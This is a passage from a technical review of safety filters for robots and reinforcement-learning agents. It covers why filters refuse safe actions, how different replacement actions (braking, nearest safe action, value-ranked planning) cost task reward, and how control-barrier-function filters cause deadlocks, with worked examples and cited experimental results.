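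Kim and colleagues point out that a filter can also be conservative because it simulates only one step of the robot's own policy before the backup policy takes over. Suppose a robot is moving too fast to stop in front of a pillar but is already steering around it. If the backup brakes in a straight line, the simulated robot hits the pillar, so the filter intervenes even though the robot was safe. The gatekeeper method simulates the robot's own policy for various lengths of time before the backup takes over. It lets the robot continue because braking is safe again once the robot is past the pillar. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper never intervenes where the one-step check would not.

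Designers can also enlarge the safe set by choosing better backup policies. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) looks for backup policies and terminal sets that together give a larger safe set. *SafeSpace* (2026) combines the safe sets of several backup policies. This works because the union of controlled invariant sets is itself controlled invariant, as explained at the start of the report, so a robot that can brake or swerve may enter any state from which at least one of these keeps it safe. Predictive safety filters, which *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) reviews, plan a new path to the terminal set at each step, so they need no fixed backup policy.

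A safety filter has to intervene when its planner finds no safe path, even if one exists. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* reports a test in which the filter drew 757 candidate plans at every step while vehicles crossed an intersection without traffic lights. The test had 100 runs each with three, four and five vehicles. Without the filter, vehicles collided in 4, 12 and 15 runs, respectively. With the filter they never collided, but it intervened in 8, 21 and 38 runs. So in 4, 9 and 23 runs it overrode vehicles that would have crossed safely without it. The simulated motion was deterministic, so the first intervention in each of those runs blocked a safe action.

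### When a filter cannot tell safe from unsafe

A filter can also be conservative because it has too little information. If the vehicle's sensor gives the distance only in steps of 0.25, the filter has to treat a distance of 0.74 as 0.5, so it allows a speed of 1 when 1.22 would be safe.

The problem is harder to spot in robots that plan from camera images. Many of them use a world model, a neural network that predicts what an action will do. The world model compresses the image into a list of numbers, called a latent, and the filter often takes this list as input instead of the image. If a safe and an unsafe situation have the same latent, the filter can't tell them apart, so a filter that rarely lets a failure through will reject both.

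Mootz and colleagues measure how much conservatism a latent forces on a filter. They take logged actions with known outcomes and sort them into cells, each of which holds similar latents and similar actions. They need cells because two logged situations almost never have exactly the same latent. The overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe action. If cell $j$ holds $a_j$ safe and $b_j$ unsafe actions, the overlap is

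$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

Suppose one cell holds 40 safe actions, another holds 50 safe and 1 unsafe, and a third holds 10 safe and 20 unsafe. Then 60 of the 100 safe actions share a cell with at least one unsafe action.

Mootz and colleagues prove that the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that a filter with one decision per cell can refuse if it accepts no unsafe action in the log. Such a filter has to refuse every cell that holds an unsafe action, including all the safe actions in that cell. If it refuses only those cells, the share of safe actions it refuses equals the overlap. In the example, the robot loses 50 safe actions because of a single unsafe one.

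They tested this in a simulated maze, where a planner pushed a ball towards a goal. The maze was U-shaped with seven free cells, and in each episode a block occupied a randomly chosen cell. Only the camera showed the block. Each action consisted of five pushes, and when the filter refused one, the ball braked instead. An action counted as unsafe if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that followed. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions, about 17% of them unsafe.

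The three filters used different latents. The first came from a world model trained without safety labels, and the second from a world model also trained to predict the labels. The third came from a separate encoder, trained only on the labels and used alongside an unchanged world model. Mootz and colleagues set each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of unsafe actions. They also ran a reference filter that received the block's true position from the simulator.

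| What the filter reads | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Full state (reference) | – | 26% | 74% | 3% | 0% |
| World model's latent | 96–97% | 30% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Latent trained with safety labels added | 94–96% | 32% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

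The share of goals reached covers the 109 episodes in which the block did not cut the ball off from the goal, and the contact figures cover all 150. With the learned filter that has a separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter and touched the walls and the block far less often. The other two learned filters prevented contacts about as well, but with them the ball reached roughly half as many goals.

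In a further test, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the world model's latent gave both scenes the same answer every time, refusing both in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. The block was in the images, but the encoder had dropped it. The separate encoder's filter distinguished the scenes in 86% of the pairs, and the filter with the added labels did so in 10%.

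The overlap ranks the three filters roughly, but it doesn't predict what share of safe actions a trained filter refuses. The world model's latent has an overlap of 96%, yet its filter refused only 30% of safe actions, because a trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell. The overlap also depends on how finely Mootz and colleagues divide the latent. For the separate encoder, it was about 53% with 50 cells and 37% with 200. Some refusals also come from how well the classifier learned, since the reference filter had all the information and still refused more safe actions than the separate encoder's filter.

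The reference filter refused 26% of safe actions and let the ball reach 74% of goals. The filter on the world model's latent refused a similar share, 30%, but let the ball reach only 39% of goals. As in the doorway example, it matters which actions a filter blocks. The comparison is inexact because Mootz and colleagues measured refusals on random actions and goals with the planner. The filter for the separate encoder also used a slightly different classifier in the planner test, which refused 19% of safe actions.

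The refusals also depend on how much risk the designer accepts. With a threshold that lets through 0.2% of unsafe actions, the filter on the world model's latent refused 67% of safe actions and the separate encoder's filter refused 28%. With a threshold that lets through 20% of unsafe actions, both refused about 4% of safe ones. Each of the two world models came from a single training run. Some of the lost goals may also be due to the braking that replaced every refused action, which the next section discusses.

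### Two shields for agents that cannot communicate

The same difficulty arises when several agents move at once and each sees only its surroundings. Yang and Yoshida (2026) compared a strict and a permissive shield on this problem in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. Their agents had to reach targets on a small grid without two of them ever entering the same cell. They couldn't communicate, and each saw only the cells within a given radius and the rough direction of its target. The shield gave every agent a list of allowed moves, chosen so that any combination of moves from the lists was safe.

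The strict shield allows only the combinations of moves that are safe in every arrangement the agents might be in, which often means each agent can only stay where it is. The permissive shield allows any moves that are safe in all the arrangements that fit what the agents observe.

Yang and Yoshida first let agents choose at random among the allowed moves. One test had two agents on a 4 by 4 grid with nine obstacles and a viewing radius of 2. Without a shield, both agents reached their targets in 27% of runs and collided in the other 73%. Both shields prevented all collisions, but the agents reached their targets in 5% of runs with the strict shield and 93% with the permissive one.

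They then trained agents by Q-learning on a 3 by 3 grid. Agents trained under the strict shield did only slightly better than agents that moved at random under the same shield. The loss formula leads one to expect this, since training can only find the best policy the shield permits, and the strict shield permitted hardly any good ones. Agents with the permissive shield reached the most targets, whether they had trained with it or received it afterwards.

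In harder settings, the permissive shield can run out of moves that are guaranteed to be safe. With three agents on the 4 by 4 grid, this happened in 41% of runs with a viewing radius of 1 and in 2% with a radius of 2. A filter that keeps the system in an invariant set always has a safe action available, so part of the permissive shield's advantage in these settings came from giving up the safety guarantee. In the training experiment, the shield never ran out of safe moves, so its advantage there did not come from giving up the guarantee.

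### Enlarging the set as data arrive

When a safe set is small because the designer knew too little, measurements can enlarge it. A road vehicle whose filter must allow for ice also drives more slowly than necessary on dry asphalt. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) describes a solver fast enough to re-solve small reachability problems while a robot runs, and suggests using it to adjust a vehicle's safety boundary to the current friction. That boundary would be only as reliable as the latest friction estimate.

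Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, build the set from data without knowing the system's dynamics. They want a set where, from every state, some policy keeps the system inside for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Their method starts with all states that meet the safety limits. It estimates from the data how likely each action is to keep the system inside and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. It then removes every state whose best action scores below $1-\varepsilon$, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. More data makes the margin smaller, so more states remain.

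A set may look safe on the data that produced it only by luck, so Hashimoto and colleagues collect a separate batch of data and use it once to test the finished set. If the set passes, the guarantee holds with a confidence the designer chose in advance.

The guarantee is much weaker than that of an ordinary invariant set because it limits the risk over only $N$ steps. Risk can build up over a longer run, as it can with the ten-step horizon of Jansen and colleagues. The method also needs an initial safe set and features of the state in which the transition probabilities are linear. Each update of the filter during training needs fresh test data, and Hashimoto and colleagues describe the online version as a practical template without a full proof.

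They tried it on a version of MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. Over 30 training runs with the learning algorithm DQN, the filter raised the number of violation-free runs from 9 to 30 and the number that reached the goal from 23 to 28. With another algorithm, SARSA, violation-free runs also rose from 9 to 30, but runs that reached the goal fell from 23 to 20. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that the filter blocked some of the fast movements the car needed. With 30 runs each, changes of three or five runs in reaching the goal could well be chance, but the gain in safety is clear.

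Larger systems need a learned safety value function instead, a neural network that estimates how close to failure the system will come if it acts as safely as possible. The vehicle doesn't need a network because its value is $d - v^2/(2b)$, the distance left after full braking. At $d = 0.5$, the value is 0.32 for a speed of 0.6, zero for a speed of 1, and negative for higher speeds. The maximal safe set contains every state whose value is not negative, so a network that learned the value exactly would leave out none of these states.

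Real networks make errors in estimating the value. Where the estimate is too low, the filter blocks safe actions, and where it is too high, the filter lets unsafe ones through, as the value-based filter of Oh and colleagues did. A designer can guard against overestimates by requiring a value of at least, say, 0.1, but for the vehicle this is the same as moving the wall 0.1 closer.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts this threshold while the system runs, by comparing the value the network predicted with the value at the state that actually followed. This lets the filter be less restrictive where the network is accurate. The method guarantees a limit on the average rate over time of actions that the learned value function rates as unsafe. If the network mistakes a dangerous state for a safe one, entering that state doesn't count against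 the limit.

A safe set doesn't have to approach the maximal one everywhere, because only the states that a good policy visits affect how much reward is lost. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent on the task and safety together. One value function estimates how safe the agent's current policy is, and this estimate caps the task value, so the agent gains nothing from reward it could collect only by becoming less safe. The states from which the policy stays safe need not cover the whole maximal set.

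Rao and colleagues prove that, for finite models, learning converges to policies that earn the most reward possible while staying safe. With neural networks, they report violations close to zero in tests, but not zero. The method also has no filter to protect the agent during training, so a designer who uses it to avoid a small safe set gives up the safety guarantee there as well.

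## Replacement actions that ignore the task

Even a filter that rejects only unsafe actions can lose reward, because it has to replace each action it rejects. Suppose a robot is heading straight for a pillar and earns one point for every metre of progress over the next two steps. The filter correctly rejects going straight on, which would cause a collision. The robot has three safe options. If it turns right by 10 degrees, it gains 9 metres, then reaches gravel and gains only 2 more. If it turns left by 20 degrees, it gains 8 metres and then 9. If it brakes, it gains 3 metres and then stands still, because it proposes going straight on again and the filter rejects that too.

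Filters choose between such options in three main ways:

- Many filters hand over to a backup policy, which here brakes. The robot earns 3.
- Others choose the safe action nearest to the proposed one, which is the 10-degree right turn. The robot earns 11.
- A few choose the safe action with the highest estimated return, which is the left turn. The robot earns 17.

All three prevent the collision, and the safe set is the same each time, but the robot loses 14 points with the backup policy and 6 with the nearest safe action. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most existing filters either replace the action or move it to the nearest safe one.

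### Braking to a safe resting state

Model predictive shielding is a common design that relies on a backup policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) developed it for systems with known, deterministic dynamics. Like the rollout-based filter of Oh and colleagues, the shield simulates the proposed action followed by up to $N$ steps of the backup policy, and accepts the action if the robot safely reaches a resting state. Otherwise, it takes the backup policy's action and repeats the check at the next step.

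A resting state is one where the robot can stay indefinitely, such as standing upright or hovering. The robot starts in a state from which the backup policy can bring it to rest. Every accepted action leads to another such state, because the shield checks for this before accepting it. Every backup action does too, because it continues a run already known to end at rest. The robot is therefore safe at every step, whatever the learned policy proposes.

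The backup policy consists of a recovery policy, which drives the robot to a resting state, and an equilibrium policy, which keeps it there. For a car, the recovery policy may brake hard. When there is no obvious choice, Bastani trains the recovery policy by reinforcement learning, with an objective that rewards only reaching a resting state, regardless of the task.

Bastani tested the method on a cart that had to move right while balancing a pole. In runs of 200 steps, the learned policy alone never let the pole tilt too far, and adding the shield reduced the distance travelled. A version without a recovery policy, which had to stay very close to a resting state, travelled least. In runs of 1,000 steps, the learned policy alone spent almost no time in safe states, while the shielded one was always safe. Some of the distance lost in the short runs may therefore have been necessary to avoid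 later failures.

The shield returns control to the learned policy as soon as a proposed action passes the check, so a running robot may need to slow down only briefly. But if the learned policy keeps proposing the same blocked direction, the backup policy brakes at every step, and the robot stops in front of the pillar when it could have steered around it. A later section covers agents that stop permanently.

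### Recovery regret

Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure this loss and call it recovery regret:

$$RR = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{I}(s)\,\big(V^*(s) - Q^*(s, \pi_{\text{backup}}(s))\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho$ describes how often the shielded agent visits each state, with later visits discounted, and $\mathbb{I}(s)$ is 1 where the backup policy takes over and 0 elsewhere. $V^*(s)$ is the best return available from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ there and acting optimally afterwards.

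In the pillar example, the best return is 17. If a robot that has braked could still gain 5 metres on the second step by turning, braking and then acting optimally would give a return of $3 + 5 = 8$, so the first braking action loses 9. On the second step the backup policy holds the robot still, which loses the other 5. The two losses add up to 14, the difference between the best return and the 3 the robot gets under the backup policy.

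The losses add up like this in general, because each step's loss is measured from the best return still available after the previous step. Dividing the recovery regret by $1-\gamma$ therefore gives the part of the lost return that arises while the backup policy is in control, and the rest comes from mistakes by the learned policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a recovery regret of 0.05 means a loss of 5 in return.

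### Planning a way round

Banerjee and colleagues keep the safety check of model predictive shielding but change what happens after a rejection. Instead of braking, a planner searches for the sequence of actions that maximises

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i\, r(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^n\, Q(s_n,a_n)$$

and considers only sequences whose states all pass the check. The sum is the reward over the next $n$ steps. The last term is the agent's own learned estimate of the return after that. The robot carries out the first action of the best plan and repeats the whole procedure at the next step. If the planner finds no plan, the backup policy takes over as before, so safety doesn't depend on the planner.

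The learned value function matters when differences in reward lie beyond the planner's horizon. In an example by Banerjee and colleagues, a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and both routes look equally good within that horizon. Further on, the right-hand route leads through a puddle that reduces the reward. The learned value function accounts for the puddle, so the planner sends the robot left.

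The theory bounds how much a planned action $a$ can lose:

$$V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a) \le 2B\gamma^n + \epsilon$$

where $B$ is the largest error of the learned value function at states $n$ steps ahead, and $\epsilon$ is the error from a limited search, which vanishes as the search grows. A wrong value estimate changes a plan's score by at most $B\gamma^n$. The planner can overrate the plan it chooses by that amount and underrate the best plan by the same amount, hence the factor of 2. If $B$ has a fixed upper limit, recovery regret shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^n$ as the planner looks further ahead.

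At the depth of 5 used in the experiments, $\gamma^n$ is 0.95 for $\gamma = 0.99$, so planning hardly improves the bound, and a more accurate value function helps much more. Halving the bound takes about 69 steps. The planner can approach the best plan only if that plan stays within states from which the backup policy can recover. If the backup policy brakes at half strength, for example, planning does not remove the loss from the small safe set.

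Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on 13 simulated tasks. Five had a fixed environment. The other eight, made up of four tasks with two kinds of vehicle each, had moving obstacles or a goal behind rotating walls with gaps. The baselines were ordinary model predictive shielding, constrained policy optimization, a Lagrangian method, a method with a fixed penalty (TD3), and, on the five fixed tasks, REVEL, which learns formally verified policies. Each result is an average over five random seeds. The table compares the two shields on eight of the tasks. In the last four, the vehicle can accelerate in any direction.

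| Task | Return, braking backup | Return, planner | Interventions per episode, braking backup | Interventions per episode, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle beside the route | 8.6 | 32.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle on the route | −1.8 | 20.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mountain car | 85.1 | 81.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Road with a speed limit | 22.7 | 22.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving obstacles | −1.3 | 13.2 | 144.1 | 9.3 |
| One rotating wall | 11.6 | 11.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
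| Two rotating walls | 11.5 | 12.7 | 28.3 | 4.5 |
| Two thick rotating walls | −0.9 | 13.0 | 239.8 | 24.2 |

Banerjee and colleagues report 29% higher returns and 76% fewer interventions with their planner than with ordinary model predictive shielding, the next best method, which brakes instead. Their tabulated returns add up to 276.3 with the planner and 196.6 with braking, so the planner's total is 41% higher. The 29% is how far the braking total falls below the planner's. On the eight changing tasks, the tabulated interventions fall by 76%, as reported, from an average of 90 per episode to 21.

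The planner helped most where braking blocked the only way forward. With two thick rotating walls, the braking backup pushed the agent back out each time it approached the first gap, and in most runs the agent never learned to get through. The planner made almost no difference where the agent rarely needed correcting, as with a single rotating wall. For a two-wheeled vehicle among moving obstacles, the return rose only from 6.3 to 7.4, well within the variation between seeds. On the mountain car, the braking backup did slightly better than the planner.

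By the end of training, neither shield intervened in the two tasks with a fixed obstacle, yet the agent trained with the braking shield earned far less reward. That agent had learned a poor policy that never triggered the shield, so its loss no longer came from replacement actions, and recovery regret measured at that point would have been zero.

### When the smallest change costs more

Replacing an unsafe action with the nearest safe one usually preserves more task performance than switching to a backup policy. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compared the two on robot tasks such as stacking blocks and wiping. The nearest-action method drew 200 candidate actions, discarded the unsafe ones and chose the one closest to the action originally proposed. Its success rate was equal or higher in six of eight settings, although the backup policy came close in most.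 It took about 220 milliseconds per step, roughly five times as long as switching to the backup policy.

But distance between actions is a poor measure of their effect on the task. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a filter that minimises the change to the current action does not account for long-run return. At the pillar, turning right changes the action half as much as turning left but earns 6 points less.

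A filter that changes each action as little as possible can also lose more reward than necessary over several steps. Suppose a robot must move 4 metres sideways within two steps to clear an obstacle, can move at most 4 metres sideways per step, and loses $x^2$ points for a sideways move of $x$ metres. Its policy proposes going straight ahead on both steps. This is still safe on the first step, so the filter changes nothing. On the second step, the filter has to impose the full 4 metres, which loses 16 points. Moving 2 metres on each step would have lost only 8.

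*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for a simulated drone that flew past two spherical obstacles to a goal. The ordinary filter used a control barrier function, which is non-negative only at safe states and may fall by at most a fixed fraction per step. Among the commands that met this condition, the filter chose the one closest to the one from the drone's own controller. The new filter kept the condition and added a neural network that estimates the least total correction still to come from each state, so it could make a small correction early to avoid a large one later.

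| Filter | Mean total correction over 100 starts | Mean time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, smallest change at each step | 200.5 | 0.31 ms |
| With the learned estimate of future corrections | 101.3 | 3.31 ms |
| Planning 15 steps ahead | 83.8 | 24.97 ms |

The drone reached the goal safely in every run with every filter, and the learned estimate halved the total correction, which is the sum over 90 steps of the squared difference between the controller's command and the command carried out. In one run, the drone's first command was safe and the ordinary filter left it alone. The new filter changed it, a correction of 0.72, but the total for the run was 93.6, compared with 218.0 for the ordinary filter.

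This result concerns the amount of correction, not task reward. It also shows that a more permissive filter can intervene more overall. The new filter alters some safe commands, so it isn't maximally permissive, but it keeps the drone closer to its controller's intended commands overall. An agent that trains with an ordinary filter could learn to move aside early by itself, which the drone's fixed controller could not do.

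When a robot's policy was learned from demonstrations and is then fixed, even a small correction can also push the robot into situations that the demonstrations don't cover. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) studies this problem for policies that are neural networks mapping images and instructions to actions, and proposes collecting more varied demonstrations.

### Choosing the safe action with the best return

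Gros and colleagues proposed choosing the safe action with the best estimated value. They prove that this yields the best possible safe policy if the estimates are exact for all safe states and actions. The values must also account for the filter's restrictions on later actions.

*Constrained Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Alipour Shahraki and Lessard, 2026) tests replacement actions that take the task into account. The method computes a value function for the task without safety limits, then uses it to choose among the commands that a safety condition allows. When a simulated spacecraft had to turn while limiting the speed of its internal wheels, the total cost was 3.2249, against 3.2211 for the best possible manoeuvre. When the spacecraft had to keep an instrument from pointing near a bright object, the cost was 3.9842 against 3.3768, or 18% higher.

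Only one of the two tests required the spacecraft to act before a limit took effect. The best manoeuvre round the bright object deviates early, while the filter follows the unrestricted plan until the safety condition stops it. Alipour Shahraki and Lessard did not tune the safety condition, which may explain part of the gap. Their method still beat two standard controllers in both tests. In the drone test of Autenrieb and colleagues, it reduced the total correction by only 6% compared with the ordinary filter, although it does not optimise that measure.

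Finding the best safe action can be hard because the value may have several peaks across the available actions. As a compromise, *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (Lin and Xu, 2026) proposes choosing the nearest safe action but counting a change as larger if it reduces the return more. Suppose a robot can avoid a collision by any mix of steering and slowing whose changes add up to 2. A steering change of $a$ reduces the return by $4a^2$ points, and a speed change of $b$ reduces it by $b^2$. The ordinary nearest action changes both by 1 and loses 5 points. The weighted one steers by 0.4, slows by 1.6 and loses 3.2 points, the smallest loss possible.

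The weighted choice is optimal when the value falls off quadratically around the proposed action, as it does here. Otherwise, Lin and Xu bound the loss by a term that grows with the cube of the size of the correction, so the method is most reliable for small corrections. It would not find the left turn around the pillar if the right turn seemed to lose almost no value. In a simulated drone flight, the method tracked the planned path more closely near obstacles than the ordinary method and took about as long to compute.

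### What the task-blind filter has in its favour

A filter that makes the smallest change to the proposed action needs no reward function, so it can serve every task. Its only information about the task is the proposed action. Suppose the designer knows only that an action's return falls by at most $L$ for each unit of distance from the proposal. The loss is then at most $L$ times the size of the change, so the nearest safe action has the lowest bound on its loss. This argument fails at the pillar because the return jumps between the right-hand and left-hand routes.

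The theorem of Oh and colleagues holds for any safe replacement action, so a poor replacement matters most when the policy is already fixed or the agent is still learning.

A designer can also use knowledge of the task to choose the replacement action while keeping it out of the safety check. In the methods of Autenrieb and colleagues, Alipour Shahraki and Lessard, and Banerjee and colleagues, the check decides which actions are safe and the value estimate only ranks them. A bad estimate therefore reduces reward but not safety. The same check can work for many tasks, with only the ranking changed. With a finite set of actions, the agent can supply the ranking itself, as in the method of Alshiekh and colleagues.

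The ranking still takes time to compute. When the shield intervenes, the planner of Banerjee and colleagues examines about 1,000 states and takes 0.4 seconds per step, during which a car moving at 10 metres per second travels 4 metres. Their code was unoptimised and ran on a single processor core, so a faster version is likely, but the search needed grows roughly exponentially with planning depth. On the hardest task, a depth of 1 did not work, and depths of 5 and 9 reached the same final return, with 9 reaching it sooner. The safety checks can also be slow, taking up most of the training time when the model is learned from data and the shield runs at every step, according to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026).

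Task-aware replacements also rest on stronger assumptions. Like ordinary model predictive shielding, the planner needs an exact, deterministic model of the robot and everything that moves around it, but it also needs the reward function. Its value estimates are poor early in training, when one agent got past the first rotating wall and then spent much of the run stuck at the second. Autenrieb and colleagues trained their network on 7,619 numerically optimised examples, all with the same controller and the same two obstacles. Changing either would require retraining, while the ordinary filter needs only the positions of the new obstacles.

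## Deadlock: filters that leave an agent safe but stuck

In a deadlock, the filtered agent stays safe but makes no progress. The previous section described one cause, a backup policy that brakes each time the agent proposes the same blocked direction. A filter that makes the smallest possible change to each action can also stop an agent permanently, even when a route to the goal is open.

### Control barrier functions

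Many smallest-change filters in continuous control, including the ordinary filter in the drone test of Autenrieb and colleagues, use a control barrier function $h$. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside, and the filter limits how fast it may fall. For a system whose state $x$ changes at the rate $f(x) + g(x)u$ under the command $u$, the limit is

$$\nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -a\,h(x)$$

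The left-hand side is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $a$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. With $a = 1$, $h$ may fall at a rate of up to 3 where $h = 3$ but may not fall at all where $h = 0$, so the state cannot cross the boundary. $h$ is a control barrier function only if every safe state has at least one command that keeps $h$ within this limit.

The designer also has a nominal controller $k(x)$, which does the task without regard to safety. A learned policy can play this part. At each moment the filter solves

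$$\min_u \; \|u - k(x)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the limit on } h$$

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a squared objective and linear constraints, which computers solve very quickly. With one constraint, a formula gives the answer.

### A point, a goal and a round obstacle

Suppose a point moves at exactly the commanded velocity, and its nominal controller steers it straight to a goal at the origin at a speed equal to its distance from the goal. A round obstacle of radius 1, centred at (2, 0), is in the way. Let $h$ be the point's squared distance from the obstacle's centre, minus 1, and let $a = 1$.

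The point starts at (4, 0), directly behind the obstacle, where $h = 3$. The nominal command is a speed of 4 towards the goal, which would make $h$ fall at a rate of 16. The filter limits that rate to 3, so it cuts the speed to 0.75. At (3.5, 0) it allows 0.42. At (3, 0), on the edge of the obstacle, it allows no movement towards the centre, which is where the nominal command points. Moving sideways would be safe, but any sideways speed is further from the nominal command than standing still, so the filter reduces the command to zero there. The point slowly approaches (3, 0) and never gets past it.

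A larger $a$ doesn't prevent the deadlock. With $a = 10$ the filter doesn't change the command at (4, 0) and slows the point only when it is closer to the obstacle, but the point still ends at (3, 0).

A small sideways push does help. Once the point is slightly to one side of (3, 0) on the obstacle's edge, the nominal command no longer points exactly at the centre. The filter removes the part of the command that points into the obstacle and keeps the part along the edge, which moves the point further from (3, 0). The offset grows about sevenfold per time unit. After a push of 0.01, the point slides round the obstacle and reaches (1.5, 0.87) in about 2.9 time units. From there, the straight line to the goal is clear.

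Tan and Dimarogonas (2021) simulated the same layout at twice the size in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*. All the paths they plotted reached the goal except one, which ended at the point corresponding to (3, 0).

### When the stop becomes a trap

Whether a push frees the point depends on how flat the obstacle is. Let $D$ be the distance from the stop to the goal and $R$ the obstacle's radius of curvature at the stop. A small offset $y$ along the edge then changes at the rate

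$$\dot y = \left(\frac{D}{R} - 1\right) y$$

For the round obstacle, $D = 3$ and $R = 1$, so the offset grows at the rate $2y$. If $R$ is greater than $D$, the offset shrinks and the point returns to the stop. This is because a filtered point slides along the edge in whichever direction brings it closer to the goal. Moving to either side of (3, 0) brings it closer if the edge is strongly curved, but takes it further away if the edge is flat.

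Suppose the obstacle is an ellipse with the same centre, 2 wide and 4 high. Its radius of curvature at (3, 0) is 4, so the stop there is stable. Two other stops, at (2.67, 1.49) and (2.67, −1.49), are unstable. A point that reaches the edge anywhere between them slides to (3, 0) and stays there. If the filter acts only very close to the edge, every start behind the ellipse within 29 degrees of the horizontal axis, seen from the goal, ends up stuck at (3, 0). The ellipse blocks the direct line to the goal for starts within 49 degrees, so about 60% of the blocked directions lead to a permanent stop.

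A round obstacle never traps a point that heads straight for the goal, because the distance $D$ from the obstacle's far side to a goal outside the circle is always greater than the circle's radius $R$.

### What determines where a system stops

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter of this kind adds stops only on the boundary of the safe set, exactly where the nominal motion points against the correction the filter can make, as at (3, 0). Their locations don't depend on $a$ or on which barrier function describes the set. The paper also proves that, for a single bounded obstacle in the plane, the number of stops is odd and there is one more unstable stop than stable ones, as with the ellipse. This assumes that each stop is either stable or a saddle, which attracts the system from some directions and repels it in others.

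There is therefore always at least one point where the agent stops. Tan and Dimarogonas point out that no smooth controller can reach the goal from every start around the round obstacle, because of the shape of the space. Some starts lead above the obstacle and others below it, and a smooth controller gets stuck on the line dividing them. A controller that can switch abruptly, for example by always turning left when it is directly behind the obstacle, avoids this problem.

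Tan and Dimarogonas mainly study a filter that puts the goal into the quadratic program. A second function $V$ measures how far the system is from the goal, and the program asks for $V$ to fall at a set rate. It may miss that rate by an amount $\delta$, at a price set by a weight $p$:

$$\min_{u,\,\delta} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|u\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p\,\delta^2$$

The system can also stop in open space, because the program may trade progress for a smaller command. In one of their examples, drift pushes a robot away from the goal at a speed equal to its distance from the goal, and the robot stops at a distance of $\sqrt{2/p}$, which is 1 for $p = 2$ and 0.1 for $p = 200$. Raising $p$ moves these stopping points as close to the goal as the designer likes, but the stopping point behind the obstacle does not depend on $p$.

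In another example, a robot whose state was its position and velocity had no stopping points in open space when $p$ was below about 0.15. At $p = 0.1$, its paths still ended at one of two stopping points on the boundary of the safe set.

A modified program starts from a nominal controller that already makes $V$ fall fast enough and minimizes the change to that controller, whereas the original program minimizes the command itself. With this modification, the robot can stop in open space only at the goal, and it settles there if it starts close enough. It can still get stuck behind the obstacle.

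### Circling and running away

A filtered system can also miss its goal without stopping. Mestres, Chen and colleagues give a three-dimensional example in which the obstacle is a ball of radius 1 centred at (2, 0, 0). The nominal motion pulls a point towards the horizontal axis six times as strongly as along it, and also turns the point about that axis. On a certain circle on the far side of the ball, the filter cancels the pull and leaves only the turning, so the point circles forever. If pushed along the surface, the point either slides to a stop at (3, 0, 0) or gets past the ball. In two dimensions, such cycles cannot occur once $a$ is large enough.

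Sometimes the state grows without bound. Suppose a vehicle on a line controls its acceleration and should come to rest at position 0. A safety rule requires its velocity to be at least its position minus 1. At position 3 its velocity must be at least 2, so it moves further from 0 and the minimum velocity rises. The rule is artificial, but Mestres, Chen and colleagues prove that every linear system with fewer commands than state variables has some safe set that causes this. No safe controller can bring the vehicle back from position 3, so this loss comes from the safety requirement itself.

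Mestres, Mousavi and Ames (2026), in *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems*, give tests for linear systems with one linear safety limit. Such a system switches between its nominal linear motion and a second linear motion while the filter intervenes. The tests count the positive real eigenvalues of the second motion, which correspond to directions in which the state steadily moves away while the filter acts. Apart from a borderline case, the system has an unwanted stopping point if the count is odd and none if it is even. If the count is above zero, some paths diverge.

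In the vehicle example, the number is 1. The vehicle has an unwanted stop at position 1 and runs away beyond it. If the rule instead limits the vehicle's speed towards a wall at position −1 to its distance from that wall, the number is 0 and there is no unwanted stop.

Mestres, Mousavi and Ames also prove that the system reaches its goal from every start if the filtered motion dies out by itself and the product of the matrices that describe the filtered and nominal motions has no negative real eigenvalue. A designer can use standard software to search for a nominal controller that meets both conditions. A conventional controller already met them for the roll of a mid-size aircraft with a limit on the roll rate.

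Tuning cannot prevent these deadlocks if the system has only one control input. Keeping the state on the boundary fully determines that input, so the motion along the boundary is the same whatever the nominal controller proposes. As a result, neither the nominal controller nor the filter's settings change the number of positive eigenvalues.

### Changing the filter or changing the controller

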